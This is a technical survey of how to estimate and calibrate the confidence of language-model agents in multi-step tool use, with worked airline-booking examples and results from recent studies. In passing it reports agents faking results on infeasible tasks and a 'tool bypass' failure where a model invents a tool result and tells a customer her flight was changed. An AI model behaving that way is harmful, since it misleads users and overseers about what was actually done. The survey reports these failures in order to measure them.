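# Uncertainty Quantification for Language-Model Agents and Multi-Step Tool Use

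## What an agent's confidence refers to

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reply from a tool, a user or some other part of its environment. Uncertainty quantification for such agents is the study of how to estimate the probability that a particular action is right and the probability that the whole task will end well. These estimates matter because agents now book travel, edit databases and send messages, and some of those actions can't be undone.

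Most available methods come from question answering, where a model receives one question and gives one answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares three families: reading off the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree, and asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Each has a weakness that is worse with agents. Many commercial models do not expose their probabilities, repeating a long task many times is expensive, and the confidence a model states tends to inflate as the record of the task gets longer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assembled a core collection of 120 papers and found almost no agent-focused work from before 2024.

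### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's customer-service agent, "Please move my Friday flight to Saturday." If nothing goes wrong, the agent makes four tool calls. It looks up the booking, and the database returns a standard fare on a Friday flight. It reads the fare rules, which allow a change for a fee. It changes the flight and gets a confirmation, then charges the card and gets a receipt. A real run would also include messages to the customer, at least to agree on the new flight and the fee.

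Write o₀ for the customer's request, aₜ for the agent's action at step t, and oₜ for the observation that comes back. A step is the pair (aₜ, oₜ). The history after step t is everything so far:

hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

If the run ends after n steps, hₙ is the trajectory. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t was right and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 otherwise. Step confidence, cₜ, is an estimate of the probability that Yₜ = 1, and run confidence is an estimate of the probability that Y = 1.

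A run can succeed even if one of its steps is wrong. For example, an agent may open the wrong booking, notice that the surname does not match, and then open the right one. A run can also fail when no step is obviously to blame, as when an agent executes four flawless calls for the wrong Saturday. Anyone who wants to score step confidence must therefore first decide what counts as a right step, and then find step labels. These labels are usually missing. Of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only 4 included a judgement on every turn.

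### What a confidence of 0.8 could mean

Suppose the agent is about to call the flight-change tool and its confidence is 0.8. That might be the probability that the call is correct, meaning that it uses the right tool with the right booking and flight number. It might instead be the probability that an observation is true. The database returned "standard fare", but the record may be out of date even if the look-up call was correct. Or 0.8 might be the probability that the customer ends up on the right flight at the right price, which depends on steps the agent has not yet taken.

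There is a further question that none of these probabilities settles, namely whether stopping would help. Lin and colleagues, following earlier work, express it as an intervention advantage:

A(hₜ) = E[U | intervene, hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ]

where U is the value of the outcome and E its average over what might happen. Some invented figures show why this differs from the risk of failure. Let a correct change be worth 10 and a handover to a human colleague be worth 4, and let the chance of success be 0.8. If a wrong change costs 2, because the airline can reverse it, then continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, and a handover loses 3.6. If a wrong change forfeits a ticket that nobody can restore, at a cost of 50, then continuing is worth −2 and a handover gains 6. The run confidence is the same in both cases and the sensible decision is the opposite.

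Whether a task will succeed depends partly on whether it can be done at all. If the customer holds a basic fare that the rules do not allow anyone to change, no agent can do what was asked. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) separate a task's feasibility from the agent's chance of completing a feasible task. They built blocked versions of ordinary command-line tasks, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed, where the right response is to stop and explain why. An agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks (84.4%) but earned full credit in only 26 (40.6%). To earn full credit, it had to avoid faking a result, abandon the task by its own action, and give the correct reason. The gap between the two figures includes several kinds of lapse, not only failures to act on knowledge, but it does show that judging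 feasibility correctly did not guarantee the matching behaviour.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Confidence can be low for different reasons, which require different remedies. Lin and colleagues list four that apply to a single agent. A fifth arises when several agents pass claims to one another.

An agent may be uncertain because the request is ambiguous. "Saturday" could mean tomorrow or the Saturday after the original flight, and the agent should ask the customer which. The agent may also lack knowledge, such as whether a standard fare permits changes, and should then read the rules or pass the case on. The tools may be unreliable. If two searches return different prices for the same seat, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. Finally, an earlier error may have affected later steps. If the agent misread the booking at step 1, even the steps it then carried out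 correctly were for the wrong passenger, and it should go back and replan.

A confidence of 0.6 before the change call is compatible with any of these, so the agent cannot choose how to respond from that number alone. Asking the customer which Saturday she meant would resolve an ambiguous date, but it would not reveal whether the price is stale.

Classical statistics can split uncertainty into noise in the task and ignorance in the model by comparing many models that fit the training data about equally well. The average uncertainty within each model counts as noise, and the disagreement between models counts as ignorance, which more data could reduce. Lin and colleagues point out that this method is hard to apply to language models because a deployed model is one fixed set of weights. If it is the only candidate, there is no disagreement to measure, so the ignorance term is zero and the formula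 counts missing knowledge as noise. One substitute is to train several lightweight variants of the model and compare them. The distinction between noise and ignorance is also less clear for agents, because an agent can often reduce the uncertainty from a noisy tool reply by querying the tool again.

Low confidence in an action may not mean that the action is likely to be wrong. If two Saturday flights suit the customer equally well, a model may divide its probability evenly between them, though neither choice would be a mistake. Oh and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell whether high uncertainty at a step means that the agent does not know the right action or that several actions are right.

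### A trajectory as a random process

To put the request, the actions and the observations on one footing, Oh and colleagues treat the whole trajectory as a random process. Their formulation adds an environment state, E, with two parts. One is the log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full. The other is the state of the underlying database, which the agent sees only through its tools. At each step the agent draws an action given the previous state and observation, a fixed rule updates the state, and the environment draws an observation given the action and the new state. The probability of a trajectory is then a product:

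P(trajectory) = P(E₀, O₀) × ∏ₜ [P(Aₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁) × P(Oₜ | Aₜ, Eₜ)]

Here E₀ is the task specification and O₀ the initial query; capital letters mark quantities that are still random.

Now measure uncertainty by the negative logarithm of probability, or by its average, the entropy. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total uncertainty U separates into contributions:

U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σₜ [U(Aₜ | Eₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁) + U(Oₜ | Aₜ, Eₜ)]

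The first term is for the task and the query, and each step adds one term for the action and one for the observation. If the model gave its look-up call a probability of 0.9 and the reply had a probability of 0.5, that step adds about 0.15 + 1 = 1.15 bits.

Confidence in a single answer is a special case. With one step, no tools and a fixed task, the sum reduces to U(O₀) + U(A₁ | O₀), where the first term is the ambiguity of the question and the second is the uncertainty of the answer given the question. Most work on question answering estimates only the second term. Multi-step reasoning without tools is another special case, which keeps the action terms but drops the observation terms.

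The decomposition is useful for tracking uncertainty, but it does not give a probability of success. A stale fare table that returns the same wrong price every time is predictable, so its observation term is close to zero even though the observation is false. Oh and colleagues concede that their formulation may not suit settings with unreliable or adversarial observations, and that these may need an explicit model of trust in the evidence. The observation terms are also hard to estimate. When the researchers used an agent's own model to estimate how surprising a simulated user's messages were, the results deviated markedly from the simulator's actual probabilities.

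A second difficulty is that entropies are never negative, so their sum cannot fall during a run, even when the agent asks the customer exactly the right question. Oh and colleagues sketch a prototype correction that subtracts the information gained when an action is both interactive (reading a record, asking for clarification) and grounded in the facts of the conversation. It subtracts nothing for planning silently, changing the database or reporting a result.

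They require only that an estimate's average uncertainty be lower over successful runs than over failed ones. An estimate can meet this requirement even if its values for the two groups overlap so much that it is of little help with any particular run, so judging an estimate takes sharper measures.

### Calibration and discrimination in ten runs

Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match observed success rates, so that, for example, 80% of the runs given a confidence of 0.8 succeed. They discriminate if successful runs get higher confidence than failed ones. These are separate properties, and the standard metrics weight them differently.

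In a hypothetical example, the airline agent handles ten requests, of which six succeed and four fail. Three estimators each assign a confidence to every run. The constant estimator gives 0.6 each time. The two-level estimator gives 0.9 to five runs, four of which succeed, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which succeed. The overconfident estimator gives 0.95 to the six successes and 0.85 to the four failures.

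| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Two-level | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.205 |
| Overconfident | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.291 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups runs into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the runs. For the two-level estimator, the gaps are |0.9 − 0.8| and |0.4 − 0.4|, each with half the weight, so the ECE is 0.05. ECE also depends on bin width. With bins 0.1 wide, the overconfident estimator has an ECE of 0.37. With bins 0.2 wide, its forecasts of 0.95 and 0.85 share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.91 and a success rate of 0.6, and the ECE drops to 0.31 even though the forecasts are the same.

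AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The two-level estimator ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong. With half credit for ties, its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The treatment of ties matters because agents that state their own confidence may favour a few round numbers. The formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence. Taken literally, it would give the two-level estimator 0.50 and the constant estimator 0.

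The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both it and ECE from 1, so that higher is better.) The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lin and colleagues cite a 1973 decomposition that expresses it as a calibration penalty, minus a term for how well confidence separates likely successes from likely failures, plus a term fixed by the overall success rate. In the ten runs, the success-rate term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The two-level estimator has a calibration penalty of 0.005 and a separation term of 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.24 + 0.005 − 0.04 = 0.205.

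The constant estimator happens to match the overall success rate, so it has the best possible ECE, but it is useless because it gives no reason to check one run before another. The overconfident estimator has the worst ECE, yet a cut at 0.9 separates every success from every failure. Someone with enough finished runs could repair its calibration by relabelling its numbers, but relabelling cannot make the constant estimator separate successes from failures.

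On real agents, confidence signals have so far been weak at separating successful runs from failed ones. Oh and colleagues averaged token probability, token entropy and the model's stated confidence, each over whole runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROCs for predicting success or failure were between 0.47 and 0.69. This was a pilot with one attempt per task, and in one of its four settings the agent succeeded 96.5% of the time, so the AUROCs for that setting depend on only about four failures.

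### The test environments

That pilot used τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline (50 tasks), a shop (115) or a telecoms company (114). In the telecoms tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away.

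Scores on any of these are only as reliable as the labels. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the earlier τ-bench, after the removal of tasks with faulty answer keys, ambiguous instructions or impossible dates. Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the conversations they checked in the older shop domain (12% critical to the task), compared with 16% in telecoms (6% critical). A well-calibrated estimator would look wrong on such runs. Sierra, which develops the benchmark, included corrections in its successor, τ³-bench, in March 2026.

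The older domains are also becoming easy. Sierra reports that frontier models pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. By contrast, when the new tasks that require searching company documents were released, the best model passed only 25.5% of them. At a pass rate above 80%, one run through the 50 airline tasks produces fewer than ten failures, which is too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

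## Why step confidences cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps succeed or fail independently, a run of n steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. The same reasoning suggests an obvious run confidence, namely the product of the step confidences:

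c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Multiplying the step confidences gives the correct probability that a run succeeds only if the confidences match the true success rates, the steps are independent, and a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. Agents can violate each of these conditions, and the resulting errors may partly cancel or may add up. The product is still easy to compute, and it helps explain why long tasks are hard even for agents that rarely err.

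### Calibrated steps with the wrong product

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability that a run succeeds. An agent takes two steps, and one toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the step confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

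With two steps, a single number accounts for the discrepancy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of the two steps and ρ the correlation between their outcomes. Then:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 80% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.72, but multiplying their confidences gives 0.64. Depending on the correlation, the probability can range from 0.6, when the steps never fail together, to 0.8, when they always fail together.

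With three or more steps, even a full list of pairwise correlations is not enough to determine the probability that all steps succeed. For example, two fair coins could determine the outcomes of three steps. Step 1 succeeds if the first coin lands heads, step 2 if the second does, and step 3 if the coins match. Each step has a 1/2 chance of success, so multiplying gives 1/8. Any two steps are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero, but all three succeed whenever both coins land heads, which happens 1/4 of the time.

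### The exact product

There is a product that is always right. Let qₜ be the probability that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. By the chain rule of probability:

P(every step succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The step rate pₜ is the success rate at step t across all runs, while qₜ is the success rate across only the runs with no earlier failure. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until death or breakdown, 1 − qₜ is the hazard, the chance of failing at step t after surviving every earlier step. When one coin made both steps succeed or fail together, q₂ was 1, so the product 1/2 × 1 gives the correct answer of 1/2.

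Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can badly misestimate how often whole runs succeed, even if no step influences any other. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 99% success rate at every step, and half are hard, with a 90% rate. The average success rate per step is 94.5%, and 0.945⁵⁰ is about 6%. But about 30% of 50-step runs actually succeed, because 61% of the easy runs do and almost none of the hard ones. Easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving runs, so the hazard (the chance that a surviving run fails at the next step) falls from 5.5% at the first step to about 1.1% after 50 steps, even though each task's failure rate stays constant.

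Lin and colleagues derive how far pₖ and qₖ differ at a given step k:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeeded, and ρₖ, the coupling, is the correlation between success at step k and having succeeded at every earlier step. The product of step rates is exact if the coupling is zero throughout and too low if it is positive. The last factor grows as fewer runs remain free of failures, so a given coupling has a larger effect. The factor is 1/3 when 90% of runs have had no failures and 3 when only 10% have had none.

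The error of the whole product is at most the sum of the absolute values of these gaps. This bound is of little use on long runs. If 90% of clean runs stay clean at each step, a constant coupling of about 0.13 raises the bound above 1 by step 20, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Mixtures of easy and hard tasks also make it difficult to tell whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, or risk of failing, for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the task's length would then square the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour ones. In 2026, after others had fitted more flexible curves, Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes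 on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length can't establish this. The apparent decline may come from differences between tasks, as in the example above, and could appear even if the hazard rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within it. In the mixed-task example, two runs of the same 50-step task both succeed 18% of the time, as often as a single 100-step run does. In Zhao's model, this equality means the hazard is constant. The hazard rises within tasks if pairs of short runs succeed more often than the long run, and falls if they succeed less often. Zhao applied the test to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, the results were evidence against a hazard that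 stays constant or falls on average. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test also assumes that the hazard in a short task matches the hazard in the first part of a longer one, which these data can't confirm.

### Overconfidence and dependence

An agent doesn't know its true step rates, so in practice people multiply its stated confidences. The error then has two parts. Write Πc for the product of stated confidences, Πp for the product of true step rates, and R for the probability that every step succeeds:

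Πc − R = (Πc − Πp) − (R − Πp)

The first bracket is the effect of misstated confidence, and it is positive if the agent is overconfident at every step. The second is the effect of dependence, and it is positive if the steps are positively dependent. The second bracket is subtracted from the first, so positive dependence makes an overconfident product less wrong and can't explain why a product of step confidences is far too high.

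Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy, both for single questions and for chains of four unrelated questions. The questions in a chain came either from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, or from TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and the model saw them either in one shared context or in separate ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 150 chains in each of these four conditions. It stated confidences between 0.90 and 0.98 but answered only 73% to 79% of the questions correctly. Multiplying the confidences made the overestimate much larger. Depending on the condition, the products implied that 65% to 91% of chains would be entirely correct, but only 29% to 42% were.

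Errors had a measurable positive correlation only on mathematics questions in a shared context. In that condition, the mean product of stated confidences was 0.840, the product of true step rates was 0.372, and the share of fully correct chains was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore inflated the estimate by 0.468, and the correlation between errors offset 0.048 of that.

This is good evidence that multiplication magnifies overconfidence, but we can learn little from it about how strongly agents' errors depend on one another, because no question in a chain relied on the answer to another. The only positive correlation was small, at 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159, not corrected for testing four conditions).

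Calibration at each step also does not determine what information the confidence uses. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, an agent that always states 0.945 is calibrated, and so is one that recognises the type of task and states 0.99 for easy tasks and 0.90 for hard ones. Multiplying the constant confidence over 50 steps gives 6% for every run, while multiplying the task-specific confidences gives the correct values of 61% for easy tasks and 0.5% for hard ones.

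The effect of dependence between steps is easy to get backwards. If each of n steps fails with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure is at most nε, however the steps depend on one another. So with a fixed error rate, positively correlated errors cannot make a long task exponentially more likely to fail than independent errors would, contrary to what *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues. Its argument could hold only if the step error rate itself rises during the run.

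A model's earlier mistakes may well lead it to make more, an effect that Sinha and colleagues (2025) call "self-conditioning" in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. From a manual reading of failed runs, they estimate that something similar occurred in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in the simulated shop WebShop and 20% on the general-assistant questions of GAIA. They caution that judging which steps are correct in these tasks is subjective.

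If an agent is right 90% of the time before its first error and 50% of the time afterward, its chance of getting two steps right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Its overall success rate at step 2 is only 86%, because some runs already contain an error from step 1. Multiplying the overall rates for the two steps therefore gives 0.9 × 0.86 ≈ 77%, which is too low. When one error makes others more likely, later step rates fall and a run that has gone wrong becomes harder to rescue, but the chance of a run with no errors stays the same.

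### Coupling in ALFWorld

Lin and colleagues used the household chores in ALFWorld to measure dependence where later steps do build on earlier ones. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted 134 games, with at most 50 steps per attempt. The analysis covers 512 episodes for Qwen, of which 51.4% succeeded, and 416 for Llama, of which 31.7% succeeded. Llama was also scheduled for 512 episodes, but the researchers discarded three batches of 32 because the planning program used for labelling took too long, which may have removed some awkward situations. Each agent played each game three or four times on average, with some randomness in its choices, so the researchers could compare runs of the same game and separate the effect of earlier errors from that of the game's difficulty.

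ALFWorld includes a hand-coded planner that computes a route to the goal from any position. By default, Lin and colleagues count a step as right if it does not lengthen the remaining plan, so a step that achieves nothing still passes. They also tried two other labels, one based on whether the action was admissible and one that requires strict progress. The within-game coupling, averaged over steps, was as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

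| Label for a right step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Does not lengthen the plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| Admissible action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| Strict progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The direction is consistent, but for Qwen the size varies elevenfold depending on the label. About 96% of Llama's steps pass under the default label, leaving few failures for estimating a correlation.

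Even weak coupling had a large effect over many steps. For Qwen under the default label, the product of true step rates at step 20 was 0.490, while the share of runs with a clean record was 0.622. At step 50 the product was 0.139, about half the actual share of 0.274. Both gaps were within the theoretical bound, but at step 50 the bound was 0.757, so almost any gap would have been within it. Differences in difficulty between games probably explain much of the gaps, since the coupling was 0.079 when the researchers pooled all games and 0.035 when they compared runs of the same game.

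The agents' stated step confidences in these runs were lower on average than the rate at which steps passed the default label, the reverse of what happened with the question chains. A product of stated confidences may therefore err in either direction. (The agents' forecasts for the whole run behaved differently again, and drifted towards overconfidence.)

### After the first error

An episode can fail even if none of its steps lengthens the plan. Of Qwen's 512 episodes, 201 contained at least one step that lengthened the plan, and about 20 of those succeeded anyway. The other 311 had no such step, but the overall success rate of 51.4% implies that about 68 of them failed. These 68 make up 27% of all failed episodes, which matches the figure of 0.274 at step 50. That figure therefore seems to describe the episodes still running when the budget ran out, nearly all of which failed. It is not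 an estimate of task success.

The first error came about 35% of the way through the episode for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agents' mean stated confidence in the action at that step was 0.856 and 0.844, so a monitor that paused only when confidence fell below 0.8, for example, would have missed most of these errors. In about 60% of the affected episodes, the remaining plan later returned to its length before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's affected episodes and 8% of Llama's succeeded, compared with roughly 78% and 71% of their episodes without an error.

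Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing early errors, which left too few to finish. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the episodes with a larger step budget, and difficult games could cause both the early errors and the failures.

Failures elsewhere also tend to begin early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents succeed despite an early mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failure in long runs less to the number of errors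 than to a first error that the agent can't detect or undo.

### Where the algebra stops

The chain rule gives the probability that no step fails. This equals the probability of task success only if any failed step fails the whole task, but many agents retry and repair failed steps. Suppose an agent fails 1% of its steps but fully repairs half of those failures without taking extra steps, leaving 0.5% of steps with unrepaired failures. Its success rate over 100 steps is then about 61%, whereas multiplying the step success probabilities gives 37%.

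Real recovery rates vary widely. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Two language models proposed the annotations and three researchers checked them. Without help, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. If a single error always caused the task to fail, all three figures would be zero.

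Recovery rates are much lower in *ReflectPO* (2026), which examined a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on τ²-bench and BFCL. A judge model found at least one error in 96% of runs on τ²-bench and 79% on BFCL. The agent recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had errors.

Repair also changes the number of steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The n in 0.99ⁿ therefore depends partly on how the run goes and can't be determined from the task in advance. Several methods replace the product. The one in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) avoids both problems by modelling a run as a chain of states that ends in either success or fatal failure. The agent can pass through the intermediate states more than once, and reliability is the probability of reaching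 success within a given number of steps.

The other limit is the step label, because annotators may disagree about where a run went wrong even after it has ended. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues' annotations placed the origin of the failure earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. Wang and colleagues' annotations mark where the state of the task first deviated, while the human annotators marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

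Lin and colleagues point out that the product rule is true by definition if a step is labeled right whenever some successful continuation still exists after it. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are right. Suppose the airline agent cancels the customer's Friday ticket as planned, but the last Saturday seat has gone and the airline won't restore the old ticket. Under this label the cancellation is wrong, even though it went as planned, because success is no longer possible. But to apply the label during the run, the agent would have to know whether success is still possible, which is close to the question that the run confidence was supposed to answer.

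*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that the confidence at every step should instead predict the eventual outcome, because a long task may have many valid paths and no single right action at each step. These forecasts don't need to be multiplied, because the latest one already applies to the whole run. If the agent gives 0.8 after step 3 and 0.7 after step 4, its run confidence is 0.7. This approach doesn't require step labels, but it doesn't tell the agent whether its next tool call is correct.

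## Scoring a single tool call

Just before an agent acts, it needs to know whether the call it has drafted is right. Suppose the airline customer wrote on Friday 9 October about a flight on Friday 16 October, and the agent has drafted this call:

`change_flight(booking="K7PQ2M", flight="AL318", date="2026-10-17")`

The draft combines three decisions: to call a tool instead of replying to the customer, to use `change_flight` instead of another tool such as `cancel_booking`, and to fill in these arguments. By the chain rule, the probability that the call is right is:

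P(right call) = P(a call is needed) × P(right tool | a call is needed) × P(right arguments | right tool)

With invented values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.85, the product is about 0.81. The individual factors also show where the uncertainty is. Here it is mostly in the arguments, so the agent should check the date rather than look for another tool.

*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) divides errors in a similar way. An agent may pick an unsuitable or non-existent tool, call a tool at the wrong time, or use the right tool incorrectly. A program can catch some of these errors without a confidence estimate by checking the call against the tool's schema, the formal list of arguments it accepts. This check can detect a missing booking number, but it can't determine whether the customer meant 10 or 17 October.

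### What each error costs

Changing a passenger's flight unnecessarily does more harm than an unnecessary look-up, which only wastes a second. Failing to call a tool can also do harm. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) counts "tool bypass" as an error, where the model makes up a result instead of calling the tool. The airline agent would then tell the customer that her flight had changed when it had not. Because the harms differ, Lin and colleagues recommend separate estimates and thresholds for whether to call a tool and for how to set its arguments.

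Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, derive the threshold from the costs. Let r be the value of executing a right call, w the value of executing a wrong one, and s the value of holding back, which for simplicity is the same whether the draft was right or wrong. Executing is better on average when the confidence c satisfies:

c > (s − w) / (r − w)

With the earlier values of 10 for a correct change and 4 for a handover, the threshold is 6/12 = 0.5 for the reversible change, where an error has a value of −2, and 54/60 = 0.9 for the irreversible one, where an error has a value of −50. Because the rule compares confidence with a fixed number, a good ranking is not enough and the confidence must also be calibrated.

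### Whether to call at all

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) introduced an early method for deciding whether to call a tool. Its agent, UALA, answers a question from memory and measures the uncertainty of that answer, for instance from its token probabilities. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the agent searches Wikipedia or Google. Han and colleagues set the threshold using the uncertainty of answers the model had gotten right, taking the 90th percentile in most experiments. At that setting, about 10% of correct answers should trigger a needless search, but setting the threshold this way does not guarantee that any particular share of wrong answers will trigger one.

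On 500 HotpotQA questions, UALA with GPT-3.5 answered 38.2% correctly using 403 tool calls. ReAct, a standard agent that uses tools on every question, answered 32.0% correctly using 2,114 calls. The same model reasoning from memory, with no tool calls, scored 34.8%, and a majority vote over nine such answers scored 39.4%. Searching every time made the model worse, so much of UALA's gain over ReAct came from searching less. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, UALA with LLaMA2-70B scored 56.7%, below the model's 64.7% without tools. Its score rose to 69.8% only when it fell back on memory after a search produced no answer. Both models are old, and the savings may be smaller for newer models that search well.

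UALA's test also measures uncertainty about the answer, not how much a tool call would help. A model can have high confidence about what standard fares usually allow and still need to look up this customer's fare. Whether the agent should make a call that changes something depends on permission as well as knowledge. If the customer has not accepted the fee, the agent should not call `change_flight`, however confident it is about the date.

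### Token probabilities

A language model generates a call one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns each token a probability. If the model gives `change_flight` 0.98 and `cancel_booking` 0.01 where the tool's name begins, 0.98 can serve as confidence in the choice of tool. When a name takes several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs. The probabilities of each argument's tokens give a separate score for that argument.

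Much of a call is fixed syntax, such as brackets, quotation marks and field names, which distorts the average token probability. Suppose a call has 30 tokens, and 25 of them are syntax with probabilities close to 1. Of the other five, the day of the month has a probability of 0.5 and the rest are almost 1. The average over all 30 tokens is 0.98, so the uncertainty about the date barely shows. The average over the five content tokens is 0.90, and the minimum and the product are both 0.5. Syntax can distort the product too, because 25 tokens at 0.99 each multiply to only 0.78.

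The largest comparison of these scores is *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026). Eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters answered single requests from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Ye and colleagues compared each parsed call with the reference answer and tested how well each score separated right calls from wrong ones. They excluded the roughly 3% of calls that would not parse, since those can't execute and do no damage. The AUROCs below are averages over the eight models. The first column pools four kinds of solvable request, and the second adds requests that none of the offered tools can meet.

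| Signal | Solvable requests | Unsolvable requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Least likely token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average over tokens | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Self-assessment | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The standard error for a typical single model was between 0.02 and 0.03, so most of the differences are small. The average over tokens had an AUROC of 0.76 on requests for one call and 0.72 on requests for several parallel calls, but only 0.71 when Ye and colleagues pooled the two. The pooled result matters because an agent would normally apply one threshold to all its calls.

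Dropping the syntax tokens improved calibration and left the ranking of calls almost unchanged. Subramani and colleagues also found worse calibration when they included formatting tokens. Even without those tokens, the product of probabilities was a poor estimate of the chance of success. On calls by three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a smoothed version of ECE was between 0.18 and 0.31. It fell to between 0.03 and 0.05 after they replaced each product with the success rate of training calls that had similar products.

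A token's probability also depends on everything the model wrote before it. If the agent's reasoning ends with "so the new date is 17 October", the date in the call will have a probability close to 1, because the model already chose it in the reasoning. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) scores only the action tokens and leaves the reasoning tokens to future work, so its scores could miss doubt about choices made in the reasoning.

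### Resampling and equivalent calls

Sampling both the reasoning and the call several times can reveal a choice that the model made before it began to write the call. Suppose that out of ten samples, six change the flight to 17 October, three change it to 10 October and one asks the customer a question. The agreement rates are 0.9 for whether to call a tool (nine of ten samples), 1 for which tool to call (all nine choose `change_flight`) and 0.67 for the date (six of the nine).

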